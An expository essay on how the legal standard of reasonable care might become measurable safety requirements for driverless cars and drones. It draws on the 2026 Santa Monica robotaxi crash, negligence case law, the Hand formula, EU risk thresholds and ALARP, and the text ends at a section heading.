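# Turning the legal standard of reasonable care into measurable safety requirements for autonomous systems before deployment

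## Reasonable care in law and what a measurable version must supply

Reasonable care is the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take in the same circumstances. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who takes less care and injures another person as a result is liable in negligence. Judges and juries apply this test after the injury, but the companies that build driverless cars, drones and similar machines, and the officials who regulate them, have to decide before release whether a machine is safe enough. Some of them want to turn the legal test into a quantified requirement, a safety condition stated as a measurable quantity with a pass mark.

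### One crash and two sets of questions

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, though a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet back. The robotaxi braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

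Waymo defends the car by comparing it with a model of a fully attentive human driver. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while the modelled driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Five days after the crash, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (NHTSA's notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison seems to begin when the child appears and to take the car's approach to the queue as given, whereas NHTSA's question includes that approach. A driver who had slowed to 10 mph on seeing the school traffic might have stopped in time with ordinary reflexes.

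If the girl's family sued, a court would ask whether the car's conduct fell short of reasonable care in that one incident. An engineer working a year earlier, without those facts, needed to know how fast the car may pass a line of stopped vehicles near a school, how often a child steps out of such a line, how often an impact at a given speed is tolerable, and how many test miles or simulated runs would be enough to show that the car meets the target.

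The hardware and software that drove the Jaguar make up an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without a human. Waymo classes it as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body, meaning that no human has to take over but the system drives itself only in certain areas or conditions. Engineers call those areas and conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain (ODD).

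### Negligence and the reasonable person

A claimant in negligence usually has to prove four things, which Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, set out in a paper on encoding British traffic rules for driverless cars. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care; the defendant breached it; the victim suffered damage; and the breach caused the damage. Open Casebook's *Negligence*, a teaching text for American law students, counts five elements. (American courts commonly split causation in two, asking whether the breach in fact produced the harm and whether the harm was close enough to the breach for liability to attach.)

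In the Santa Monica case, duty and damage would be easy to establish, because drivers owe care to pedestrians and the girl was hurt. The dispute would be over breach and causation. Even if her family persuaded a jury that 17 mph was too fast, they would still have to show that a slower approach would have prevented or reduced her injury. Before release there is no victim, so there is no damage to trace to a cause. Breach is the element that engineers can test for in advance. Unlike a damages claim, their test has to detect carelessness that has not yet hurt anyone.

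The classic definition of breach comes from Baron Alderson in *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (Court of Exchequer, 1856). He defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, guided by the considerations that ordinarily govern human affairs, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. The case concerned a fire-plug, a wooden stopper in a water main, that had worked well for 25 years. In January 1855 one of the most severe frosts on record set in, ice built up around the plug, and in February water forced its way through the ground into Blyth's house. A jury found for Blyth, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict. Alderson held that a reasonable man plans for the temperatures of ordinary years, and that the company had guarded against the frosts that experience would lead prudent men to expect. Baron Martin added that holding the company liable without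 negligence would make it an insurer.

The test is objective. The court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant believed. This makes the test easier to apply to machines. Carelessness and inattention are states of mind, as Sartor and colleagues point out, and only humans have them, but anyone can compare a car's driving with a careful person's.

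*Blyth* also shows how much the definition leaves out. Alderson in effect set a design condition, the frost of an ordinary year, but never said how rare a frost must be before a prudent company may ignore it, such as one winter in twenty or one in a hundred. The judges could decide the case without that figure because the frost of 1855 was so far outside experience, but someone writing a specification for fire-plugs would have needed it.

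### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to quantify the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. A tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor. The row broke loose, and a tanker's propeller punched a hole in one barge, the *Anna C*, which sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody else was aboard to notice the leak.

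Was it careless of the owner to leave the barge unattended? Hand went through a century of decisions on absent attendants and found "no general rule". The owner's duty, Hand wrote, depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

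The natural way to use the formula is to compare the cost of each additional precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a car has a 1-in-10,000 chance, over its lifetime, of causing an injury valued at $5 million, which is an expected loss of $500. A $200 sensor that halves the chance prevents $250 of expected loss, so leaving it out is negligent. A second $200 sensor that halves the remaining chance prevents only $125, so the maker may leave it out. A maker who evaluated the two sensors only as a package would compare a $400 cost with a $375 benefit and wrongly reject both.

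If the original chance of injury were 1 in 12,500, the first sensor would save exactly what it costs, so the verdict on the maker depends on knowing the probability of a very rare event to within about 20 percent.

### Why courts seldom calculate

Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbor and that an attendant cannot be confined to the barge, then held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (2d Cir. 1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he restated the equation but largely retreated from it. He wrote that the cost of care is the only term that can ever be estimated, and often not even that, and that statistics on probability are never available. He called attempts to quantify the terms "illusory" and useful at most for drawing attention to whichever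 factor decides the case.

Judge Richard Posner, the formula's leading advocate, faced the same difficulty in the Seventh Circuit's *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc* (1987). An intruder had pried open the sliding door of a hotel room and attacked the guest, who argued that the hotel should have fitted a better lock, hired more guards or taken other precautions. Nobody gave the jury figures for what these precautions would cost. Posner wrote that such figures are usually missing, so juries judge the formula's factors by intuition instead of measuring them. For that reason, he said, the formula has "greater analytic than operational significance".

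Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, goes further and denies that courts apply the formula even roughly. By Wright's count, Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions but never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Between 1947 and mid-2002, the federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's own court. The formula is almost absent from the standard instructions that judges read to juries. Wright's explanation is that courts care who bears a risk and who profits from it, whereas the formula adds everyone's gains and losses together. In the sensor example, the maker or the buyer keeps the 200 dollars and a pedestrian suffers the injury. Many people would think the maker wrong to leave the sensor out even if the sensor would prevent only 150 dollars in expected harm.

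Posner answered in *McCarty* that Illinois courts weigh the same factors in the same relation, though they do not cite the formula. A third reading, in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, still compares burden with expected loss but does not total them across people. It compares the burden on the person who bears most of it with the expected loss of the person most at risk. This could change the answer wherever a small risk is spread over a great many people.

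Hand's complaint about missing statistics applies less today. A robotaxi operator can log every mile and every collision, and can now estimate the probabilities of common kinds of crash, though perhaps not of an event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 lifetimes. More mileage data does not answer Wright's objection, which is about whether one person may risk another's safety because doing so produces a net benefit overall. If Wright is right about what courts do, a design could pass the calculation and still look careless to a jury.

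### From the driver to the manufacturer

Most negligence suits over car crashes concern a driver, but a Level 4 car may have no driver to sue. The Jaguar in Santa Monica was empty, and NHTSA's notice lists Waymo as the manufacturer of its automated driving system. Sartor and colleagues explain that a user of such a car can be responsible only when the car has left its operational design domain or the user has asked the system to disengage. Otherwise, liability falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers, either because they supplied something defective or because the system performed worse than a human taking due care would have.

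Product liability, the law governing claims over defective products, is in principle stricter than negligence. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces the American version to a 1963 California decision that made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products regardless of fault. Under the original test, a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This meant that injured people did not have to prove carelessness with evidence that was mostly in the manufacturer's files.

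For defects of design, as opposed to a single badly made unit, the law has moved back toward negligence. Clune reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favor of a risk-utility test that closely mirrors negligence. In *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co* (1984), a case about a forklift, the Michigan Supreme Court explicitly treated a claim of defective design as a claim of negligence, in an opinion by Justice Boyle. Under New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the injured person must show that the designer left out an alternative that was practical, feasible and safer overall.

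In the Santa Monica example, the alternative design might be software that slows the car more beside stopped cars at school drop-off. A court would weigh the added safety against the added delay, or against rear-end collisions if the car brakes too readily. Clune notes that some courts have balanced the costs and benefits of the whole product, while others have considered only those of the disputed safety feature. A robotaxi that prevents many crashes overall but has a bad school-zone policy could pass the first test and fail the second.

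Judging an autonomous car also means judging design choices, which affect every car that runs the software, whereas a human driver's lapse happens once. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes one such choice. A driverless car combines readings from several sensors, and reconciling them takes time when, for example, one camera detects a pedestrian before another does. Engineers have to decide, long before any such encounter, how sure the car must be to act, knowing that waiting for certainty is itself dangerous.

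### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish a rule, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, from a standard, whose content a judge or jury works out afterwards in each case. (Engineers use "standard" for published technical requirements, many of which a lawyer would call rules.) A 25-mph limit is a rule, while "appropriate caution" is a standard. The Waymo car was travelling 8 mph below the limit before it braked for the girl, but NHTSA still had reason to investigate whether it had used appropriate caution.

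Rules tell people in advance what is required and are easy to apply, but they give bad results in cases their drafters did not foresee. In *The Negligence Issue*, the torts scholar Leon Green thought it "futile" to cover negligence by "precise anticipatory rule", because circumstances combine in endless ways. Hand reached much the same view about absent barge attendants. A standard can be applied to unforeseen cases, but it gives little guidance before they happen.

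Human drivers can work with a term as vague as "reasonable care" because an examiner interprets the rules at the driving test and common sense guides them afterwards, but software needs a precise instruction. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the British Highway Code would still leave an ambiguous specification, with "reasonable care" among its vaguer terms.

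Waiting for the courts also has drawbacks. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA must gather the evidence for a recall after something has gone wrong. Cooper and Levy doubt that this is enough of a check, and cite General Motors, which concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years while at least 124 people died. They want both safety requirements set before release and better evidence for deciding responsibility after a crash. A quantified requirement would be a rule meant to serve the purpose of a standard. A court might still not treat meeting the requirement as proof of reasonable care, because obeying a safety law generally does not settle that question.

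### Five choices in any quantified requirement

Anyone who writes such a requirement has to make five choices, and each of them can change which systems pass.

- The quantity measured. It might be deaths, injuries, collisions of any kind, or hard braking near a pedestrian. On Waymo's public safety data page, 43 percent of the collisions it reported to the federal government changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. A count that includes them gives a very different picture from one that leaves them out.
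- The comparator. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so matching them is easier than matching an attentive driver. Sometimes the comparison is simply missing: Waymo cannot estimate a reliable human rate for those sub-1-mph contacts.
- The operating conditions. A crash rate from wide suburban roads is poor evidence about a school street at drop-off, so the requirement has to name the ODD and say how much of each kind of driving counts.
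- The pass mark. Equal to the comparator, twice as safe, or something stricter where children are about.
- The statistical confidence. Take the car with a 1-in-10,000 lifetime chance of a serious injury, and run 10,000 of them to the end of their lives. There is about a 37 percent chance of seeing no such injury at all. A clean record may be luck, and the requirement has to say how much luck it will tolerate.

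Real proposals often make only some of these choices. Sogokon and colleagues quote a 2022 recommendation that the acceptable risk for US drones be consistent across all types of operation and "no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation", which are measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. This supplies a quantity and a comparator. The pass mark is odd because the wording, read literally, limits how strict the regulator may be rather than how dangerous the drone may be. The quoted sentence gives no level of confidence.

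People who work on the problem fall roughly into four camps. The first would set a numerical limit on overall risk and release any system shown to stay within it. The second would model a careful driver mathematically and require the system to avoid the collisions that such a driver would have avoided, an approach close to Waymo's 14-mph comparison. The third, made up of some lawyers, would judge each crash as a court judges a human driver's, however the fleet performs on average. The fourth distrusts any single number and would have developers commit to principles of behaviour, then defend the system in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

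## A numerical limit on overall risk

A regulator could limit overall risk by publishing one figure, such as one death per 300 million miles, and letting each maker choose how to stay within it, whether by better sensors, lower speeds or an easier ODD. This is the simplest of the four positions, and its supporters have a good case against leaving the matter to juries.

### Why publish a limit in advance

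If Waymo's engineers had known of such a limit when they designed the software that drove in Santa Monica, they could have allotted part of the permitted risk to sensor failures and part to pedestrians who step out from behind stopped cars. They would then have known when either risk exceeded its share.

A published limit also treats competing firms alike, because two companies with equally dangerous fleets would both pass or both fail. Suppose each fleet causes one death a year on average. In nearly half of all years, one company will have a death on its record and the other will have none. Only the first company would face a tort claim, and the amount it pays would depend on the state and the jury.

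Juries also know the outcome when they judge. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) discusses this bias under its own heading in its study of driverless-car litigation. Everyone who reads about the Santa Monica crash now knows that a child was behind the SUV, while a regulator setting a risk limit two years earlier would have known only that children are sometimes behind vehicles.

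The last advantage of a numerical limit is that a company must meet it before release, when nobody has yet been hurt. The threat of damages deters a company that expects to be solvent when the judgment arrives, but a start-up with one product may not expect that. Lawsuits are also slow. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023), a study of how American liability law would handle driverless cars, points out that a case can spend years in pre-trial proceedings and more years on appeal. The software may still be driving during that time.

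### Geistfeld's proposal

Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, argued in 2017 that American law already comes close to having such a limit. As NYU Law summarizes his view, established product liability law implies that a manufacturer may avoid liability if fleet data show its vehicle to be at least twice as safe as a conventional one.

One program drives the whole fleet, so when a car crashes with everything working as designed, any other car in the fleet would have done the same. Geistfeld concludes from this that a court should judge the software's driving as a whole, and that the fleet's performance is the right evidence, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash. On this view, if testing before sale shows that the fleet is safe enough, the design is reasonably safe and the manufacturer has met its duty.

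According to Pankey, Geistfeld would add federal rules because manufacturers cannot tell from the case law how much testing is enough. NHTSA would specify how many miles a company must drive, on which kinds of road, and what it must measure. It would also require software updates after sale and a warning to buyers about the crash risk that remains when everything works. The warning would include the car's yearly insurance premium. An insurer can price the fleet's risk as a unit, and the premium gives buyers a safety rating in dollars.

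Manufacturers would still face claims over broken hardware, programming errors, hacking, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. They would also be liable for negligence if they designed the car to favor its buyers over bystanders. Pankey supports the plan but doubted in 2023 that it would be adopted soon. NHTSA's "first-of-its-kind" 2022 rule on automated vehicles had mostly adapted occupant-protection standards to cars without steering wheels.

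Requiring autonomous vehicles to be twice as safe as current traffic is less demanding than it sounds. In 2024 the United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet twice as safe would have 0.6. Ordinary human-driven traffic in Britain had about 0.48 that year. Some of the gap between the countries comes from roads and speeds, and some from how people drive. Because the requirement is relative to each country's existing death rate, a car that barely meets it in the United States could be more dangerous than the average car in Britain.

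Some margin over parity makes sense because the average includes drunk drivers and test data are uncertain, but neither reason supports a factor of 2 over 1.5 or 3. The proposal also depends on courts weighing the product as a whole, and Clune found that only some courts do.

### The European figure

The European Union has put a number for overall risk into law, though in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation governs type-approval, the official permission a manufacturer needs before selling a model, for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers shuttles and robotaxis within a set area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and cars that park themselves.

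The regulation requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, the levels of risk at or below which a system may be released. The manufacturer compares these with the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. It must base the criteria on accident data where they exist, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the art. The footnote adds that 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for bringing such systems to market. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

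The regulation is unclear about which drivers set the baseline. Under its definition, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, but the definition doesn't specify how careful or competent the driver is. The careful driver appears only in the rule on acceptance criteria, as one factor to take into account. A manufacturer could therefore claim to satisfy the definition by matching average drivers, and an approval authority could object that careful drivers do better. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, also found that this regulation and the United Nations rule it builds on define what makes a risk unreasonable but not risk itself.

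### How a manufacturer would derive its own figure

Two years later, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published official guidance. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (eds. Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024) calls the footnote "merely one example" and encourages manufacturers to work out a threshold that suits their own service.

The manufacturer first identifies the human-driven service that its system would replace. The guidance pairs robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses, hub-to-hub vehicles with trucks, and automated valet parking with ordinary parking. Next, the manufacturer looks for that service's accident record in conditions like those of the system's ODD, including the country where it will operate. It then picks a measure, such as deaths, injuries or collisions per hour, kilometer or trip. Finally, it estimates the system's residual risk across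 the situations it will meet, weighting each by how often it occurs, and compares the total with the threshold.

One city's accident records may contain too few deaths to give a reliable rate. A city with 2,000 taxis, each on the road for 2,500 hours a year, would accumulate five million taxi hours annually. At the footnote's rate, those taxis would be involved in one death every two years. Ten years of records would contain about five deaths, and with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the observed rate to more than double it. A manufacturer could get a steadier estimate by including taxis across the whole country, but that estimate would also reflect driving on other streets. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that sufficiently detailed data may not exist yet, and they allow expert judgment to fill the gap.

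They also warn that drivers in fatal crashes are a poor sample of careful drivers, so a threshold taken directly from fatality statistics will be too lenient. They recommend that the manufacturer choose a stricter one. The guidance does not specify how much stricter, so the manufacturer sets a limit that it must itself meet. An approval authority must still be satisfied, but two authorities could accept quite different numbers for similar robotaxis. This discretion removes much of the equal treatment that a published limit is meant to provide.

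At the end of the procedure, the guidance has the manufacturer combine the risks of separate situations into a global figure, but it also cautions that simply adding them up can lead to wrong conclusions. Once a system has passed the regulation's other tests, most of the remaining danger should lie in rare and strange events, whose frequencies are hardest to estimate. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to support the total with qualitative argument. They also suggest tightening the criteria over time and allowing for the public's low tolerance of crashes by driverless cars.

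The latest revision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), amends definitions and test rules and adds an annex on automated valet parking, but it does not change the annex whose footnote contains the 10<sup>-7</sup> figure. Its main purpose is to prepare for valet-parking systems in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme capped each vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year. It also sets a much simpler requirement for these systems, which is that at no more than 30 km/h, the car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving. This requirement is practical in a car park, where a car can nearly always stop, but no robotaxi could meet it on an ordinary street.

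### One death per 300 million miles

At an average of 30 mph, the European figure of one death per ten million hours equals one per 300 million miles. In 2024 the United States averaged one death per 83 million miles, and Britain averaged one per 210 million. If all traffic met the European figure at 30 mph, annual road deaths would fall from about 39,000 to about 11,000 in the United States and from about 1,600 to about 1,100 in Britain.

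The comparison changes with speed, because the limit is measured in hours and most road statistics in distance. A shuttle that averages 10 mph covers 100 million miles in its ten million hours, so it could meet the footnote's limit and still be about twice as deadly per mile as British traffic. At 62 mph, a motorway speed, the same limit allows one death per 620 million miles. Hours may be the fairer unit for a pedestrian who spends all day near a slow shuttle, and miles for a passenger who wants to reach a destination. Either unit will make the test easier for some vehicles than for others.

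The figure appears to be stricter than the actual death rate in the traffic it is based on. Ciuffo and colleagues attribute it to aggregate accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. About 20,000 people a year die on EU roads. At one death per ten million hours, that would require 200 billion hours of driving a year, or about 800 hours for each of the EU's roughly 250 million cars, which is more than two hours a day. Most owners drive far less than that, and the longer hours of trucks and buses don't make up the difference, so the true rate must be higher than the footnote's, perhaps by a factor of two.

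Accident data from German motorways provide a second check on the European figure. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) starts from accident figures that work out at roughly 1.5 deaths per billion kilometers, or 1.5 deaths per ten million hours at 100 km/h. The European figure would require a third fewer deaths on roads that are already among the safest in the world, and showing before release that a system meets it would take more driving than any company can do.

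### Rival ways of choosing the limit

The EU footnote compares automated vehicles with present traffic, but engineers have other ways of deciding how much risk to accept. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four from ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise when a driving system has no fault but misreads its surroundings.

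A positive risk balance means that automation causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adopted this test in 2017, holding that a state may license automated systems only if they can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Because the test concerns net harm, a system that causes new kinds of crash can still pass if it prevents more crashes of the old kinds.

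Betschinske and colleagues give the example of automatic emergency braking, which can brake for an obstacle that is not there and cause a rear-end collision. The engineer divides the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between them. The system must go at least that far between false stops. This requirement is too strict in one respect, because many false stops hurt nobody, and too lenient in another, because the system will not prevent every rear-end collision that people now cause. An engineer can multiply the required distance by a safety factor, but has to choose the factor.

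French railway engineers use a slightly weaker test, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "generally at least as good as" an existing system whose risk society already accepts. A new system passes if its risk is equal to the old one's. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk works the same way, since it covers only risk higher than that of manual driving. Both tests have an obvious appeal to a public that already lives with cars. They also treat the present death toll as acceptable, which is a strange assumption when governments spend large sums trying to reduce it.

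Minimum endogenous mortality sets a limit without reference to human drivers. It starts from the risk of death at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten, and requires that no single technology add much to that risk. The railway standard EN 50126 sets each technology's share at one-twentieth, because a person is exposed to many technologies at once. Using recent German death rates, Junietz and colleagues put the share at 2.5 deaths per million people per year. The road death rate is about ten times that in Britain and more than forty times that in the United States. The principle protects individuals well but doesn't account for benefits, so it would forbid replacing American drivers with machines ten times safer.

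A numerical limit, like the comparison with existing systems, sets a fixed ceiling on risk. A company comfortably below the ceiling has no reason to reduce risk further, even if it could do so cheaply. Reasonable care never stops at a fixed ceiling. A company whose cars already beat the limit could pass without the $200 sensor that prevents $250 of expected harm, but Hand would have called the company negligent for leaving it out.

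### As low as reasonably practicable

The remaining principle, that a company must make risk as low as reasonably practicable, comes from the courts. It is the oldest way of turning a legal duty of care into something like arithmetic. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (Court of Appeal, 1949), the side of an underground roadway in a Welsh colliery gave way and killed a miner named Edwards. Parliament had required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board objected to the cost of propping up all of its roadways. The court held that this defence was too general and found for Edwards's widow.

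Lord Justice Asquith said the Board should have weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner has to make this computation before the accident, which makes the test useful to engineers who need one they can apply before release.

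The decision came two years after *Carroll Towing* and resembles it, with two differences that favor the victim. Asquith excuses a defendant only when a precaution costs far more than the harm it would prevent, whereas for Hand any excess was enough. And under the statute it was the owner who had to prove the disproportion. As a formula, a company must take a precaution unless

B > k × P × L,

where k is a number greater than one. Asquith gave no value for k. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, later suggested some at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. It proposed up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

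These values change the answer in the sensor example. The second sensor costs $200 and prevents $125 of expected harm, so the maker could omit it under the Hand formula. If k is 2, the maker has to fit it, because $200 is less than twice $125, or $250. A third sensor, which halves the risk again and prevents $62.50 of expected harm, is optional if k is 2 or 3 and required if k is 10.

HSE also set upper and lower limits on the risks to which the calculation applies, first for nuclear power stations in 1988 and then for industry in general. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable, whatever the benefit. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually press for more. Between these limits, a company may go ahead only after reducing the risk until any further step would be grossly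 disproportionate. Other writers set different limits. Junietz and colleagues cite an engineering text that puts the lower limit at about 1 in 10 million, the chance of being struck by lightning.

The table sets these limits beside actual road deaths, all as yearly risks to one person.

| Benchmark | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| American roads, 2024 | 1 in 8,700 |
| HSE ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
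| British roads, 2024 | 1 in 42,000 |
| British roads if all traffic met the EU figure at 30 mph | 1 in 60,000 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, one technology's share | 1 in 400,000 |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |

American traffic as a whole would be slightly too dangerous to permit under HSE's standard. The comparison is imperfect, because HSE wrote the ceiling for industrial plants, whose neighbors gain little from them, while most people who die on the roads were using a vehicle by choice. Still, the limits in the table differ by a factor of a hundred, so a regulator's choice of principle will affect which cars pass far more than any improvement in the accident data will.

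Of the four principles, this one comes closest to reasonable care because it covers precautions as well as total risk. But it loses some of the appeal of a single limit, since two companies with equal risk may get different verdicts if one of them ignored a cheap improvement. Each company must also defend its list of rejected measures, and a court or regulator may disagree about any item. The ceiling is still useful because it stops a company from defending a very dangerous machine as the best anyone can do.

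### Target levels for drones

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in approving machines against a stated level of risk. Many of them, including the EU's aviation safety agency, use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment for drone flights that are too risky for the standard rules but not risky enough to require full aircraft certification. An international group of aviation authorities designed it around a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

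The calculation multiplies three quantities: how often the drone goes out of control, how many people it would hit if it came down, and how likely a person is to die when hit. Suppose a drone flies over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometer and would sweep an area of 10 square meters as it crashed. It would hit an average of 0.01 people per crash. If every hit is fatal, the drone can go out of control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. Over countryside with a hundredth as many people per square kilometer, the limit would be once in 100 flight hours.

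Operators rarely prove such a rate. They look up the drone's size and the population density in a table, account for precautions such as a parachute and the risk of hitting other aircraft, and read off one of six levels of assurance. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design, maintenance and crew training. The authorities have done the arithmetic in advance and turned it into a checklist that small companies can follow. It takes engineering judgment to decide whether a drone that satisfies the checklist fails as rarely as the table assumes.

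A numerical limit suits the risk drones pose to people on the ground because the harm is simple. A drone falls on someone uninvolved in the flight, and the number of people below does not depend on how well it flies. A robotaxi, however, is near pedestrians all day, and its risk depends on thousands of small decisions about them. Regulators could still scale the requirement to the people exposed, so that a car would need stronger evidence of safety to drive past a school than along an industrial road at night.

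### Releasing early

Whatever principle it follows, a regulator has to decide how strict to be at the start. The best-known argument for leniency comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In her February 2017 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, RAND's Kalra (2017) called traffic crashes a public health crisis and wanted driverless cars to become "as safe as possible as quickly as possible". Later that year, she and her colleague David Groves published a model of the harm that delaying deployment would cause.

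"The Enemy of Good" compared releasing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The comparison covered hundreds of scenarios, which varied how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over the following decades, because the cars began saving lives sooner and could improve with experience on the road.

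The model is now out of date. It assumed that cars 10 percent safer might go on general sale around 2020, but companies instead introduced driverless cars a few cities at a time, as taxis that they own and can recall overnight. It also assumed that an early run of deaths would not turn the public against the technology. People still use its logic to argue that a strict limit causes deaths by delaying the technology.

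Aviation data give some support for accepting extra risk at first. Junietz and colleagues reproduce Airbus data in which each new generation of airliner began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. They propose a similar allowance for driverless cars on German motorways. When the cars are introduced, society would accept extra risk equal to one standard deviation of the yearly death rate, or about 23 fatal accidents a year. By the time the cars had replaced human drivers, the risk would have to be three standard deviations below the trend, or nearly 70 fewer fatal accidents a year.

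Critics object that the people in the extra 23 accidents would die, without being asked, so that others could be saved years later. Junietz and colleagues choose one standard deviation because an increase that size would not be noticeable in the national figures. That is a sensible way to avoid a public outcry, but it does not help the families of the people killed.

RAND's 10 percent rule is easier to defend, because it never raises the expected number of deaths. If such cars took over a tenth of American driving, that tenth would produce about 3,500 deaths a year instead of 3,900. But some people whom a drunk driver would have killed would live, and some who would otherwise have lived would die because the car missed something any sober driver would have seen. This change in who dies doesn't matter to a regulator who counts only total deaths, but it matters to a tort lawyer, because each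 person in the second group has a claim that a careful driver would have spared them.

The seriousness of the objection depends on who bears the risk. A passenger who knows the figures and gets in anyway has accepted the risk. For people outside the car, Junietz and colleagues propose a much lower limit on any new risk, one death per 4 million people a year. The risk this allows each car falls as the number of automated cars grows. They calculate that it would become stricter than the passengers' limit once Germany had about 1.6 million automated cars. They add that the problem disappears when every vehicle is automated, since no non-users remain. That may be true on motorways, which have no pedestrians, but in a city, pedestrians such as the nine-year-old crossing between two cars would still be non-users.

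The European Commission's regulation forbids a system from prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it. The 10<sup>-7</sup> figure combines the risk to both groups, so a robotaxi could become more dangerous for pedestrians and still meet it by becoming safer for passengers. A separate limit for people outside the vehicle would prevent gains in passenger safety from offsetting the added risk to pedestrians.

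## Models of a careful driver and formal driving rules

A limit on total risk does not specify how fast a robotaxi may pass a queue of cars outside a school. People who prefer a modelled driver therefore think the limit measures the wrong thing, because reasonable care is a kind of conduct. A court judging a driver asks what a prudent person would have done on that road at that moment, and gives little weight to the driver's record over the previous ten years. A specification that followed the law closely would describe what a careful driver does in a given situation and require the machine to do at least as well.

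Such a specification would also protect people who face more risk from a fleet that is safer only on average, since preventing crashes elsewhere would not excuse a collision that a careful driver would have avoided. Engineers can test early whether a system meets it, because they can simulate one situation thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas measuring deaths per hour takes years of driving.

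British and United Nations rules refer to a "careful and competent" driver, meaning one who is attentive, unimpaired and skilled, and so better than the average driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines "careful" as recognizing a risk in time and "competent" as handling the car well once the risk is there. Engineers build these two qualities into a reference driver model, which simulates a driver's response to show which collisions a careful human would have avoided. Dangerous cars will pass the comparison if the modelled driver reacts too late, but Wang and colleagues warn that cars built to match an overly cautious model may drive too cautiously to be much use.

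### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

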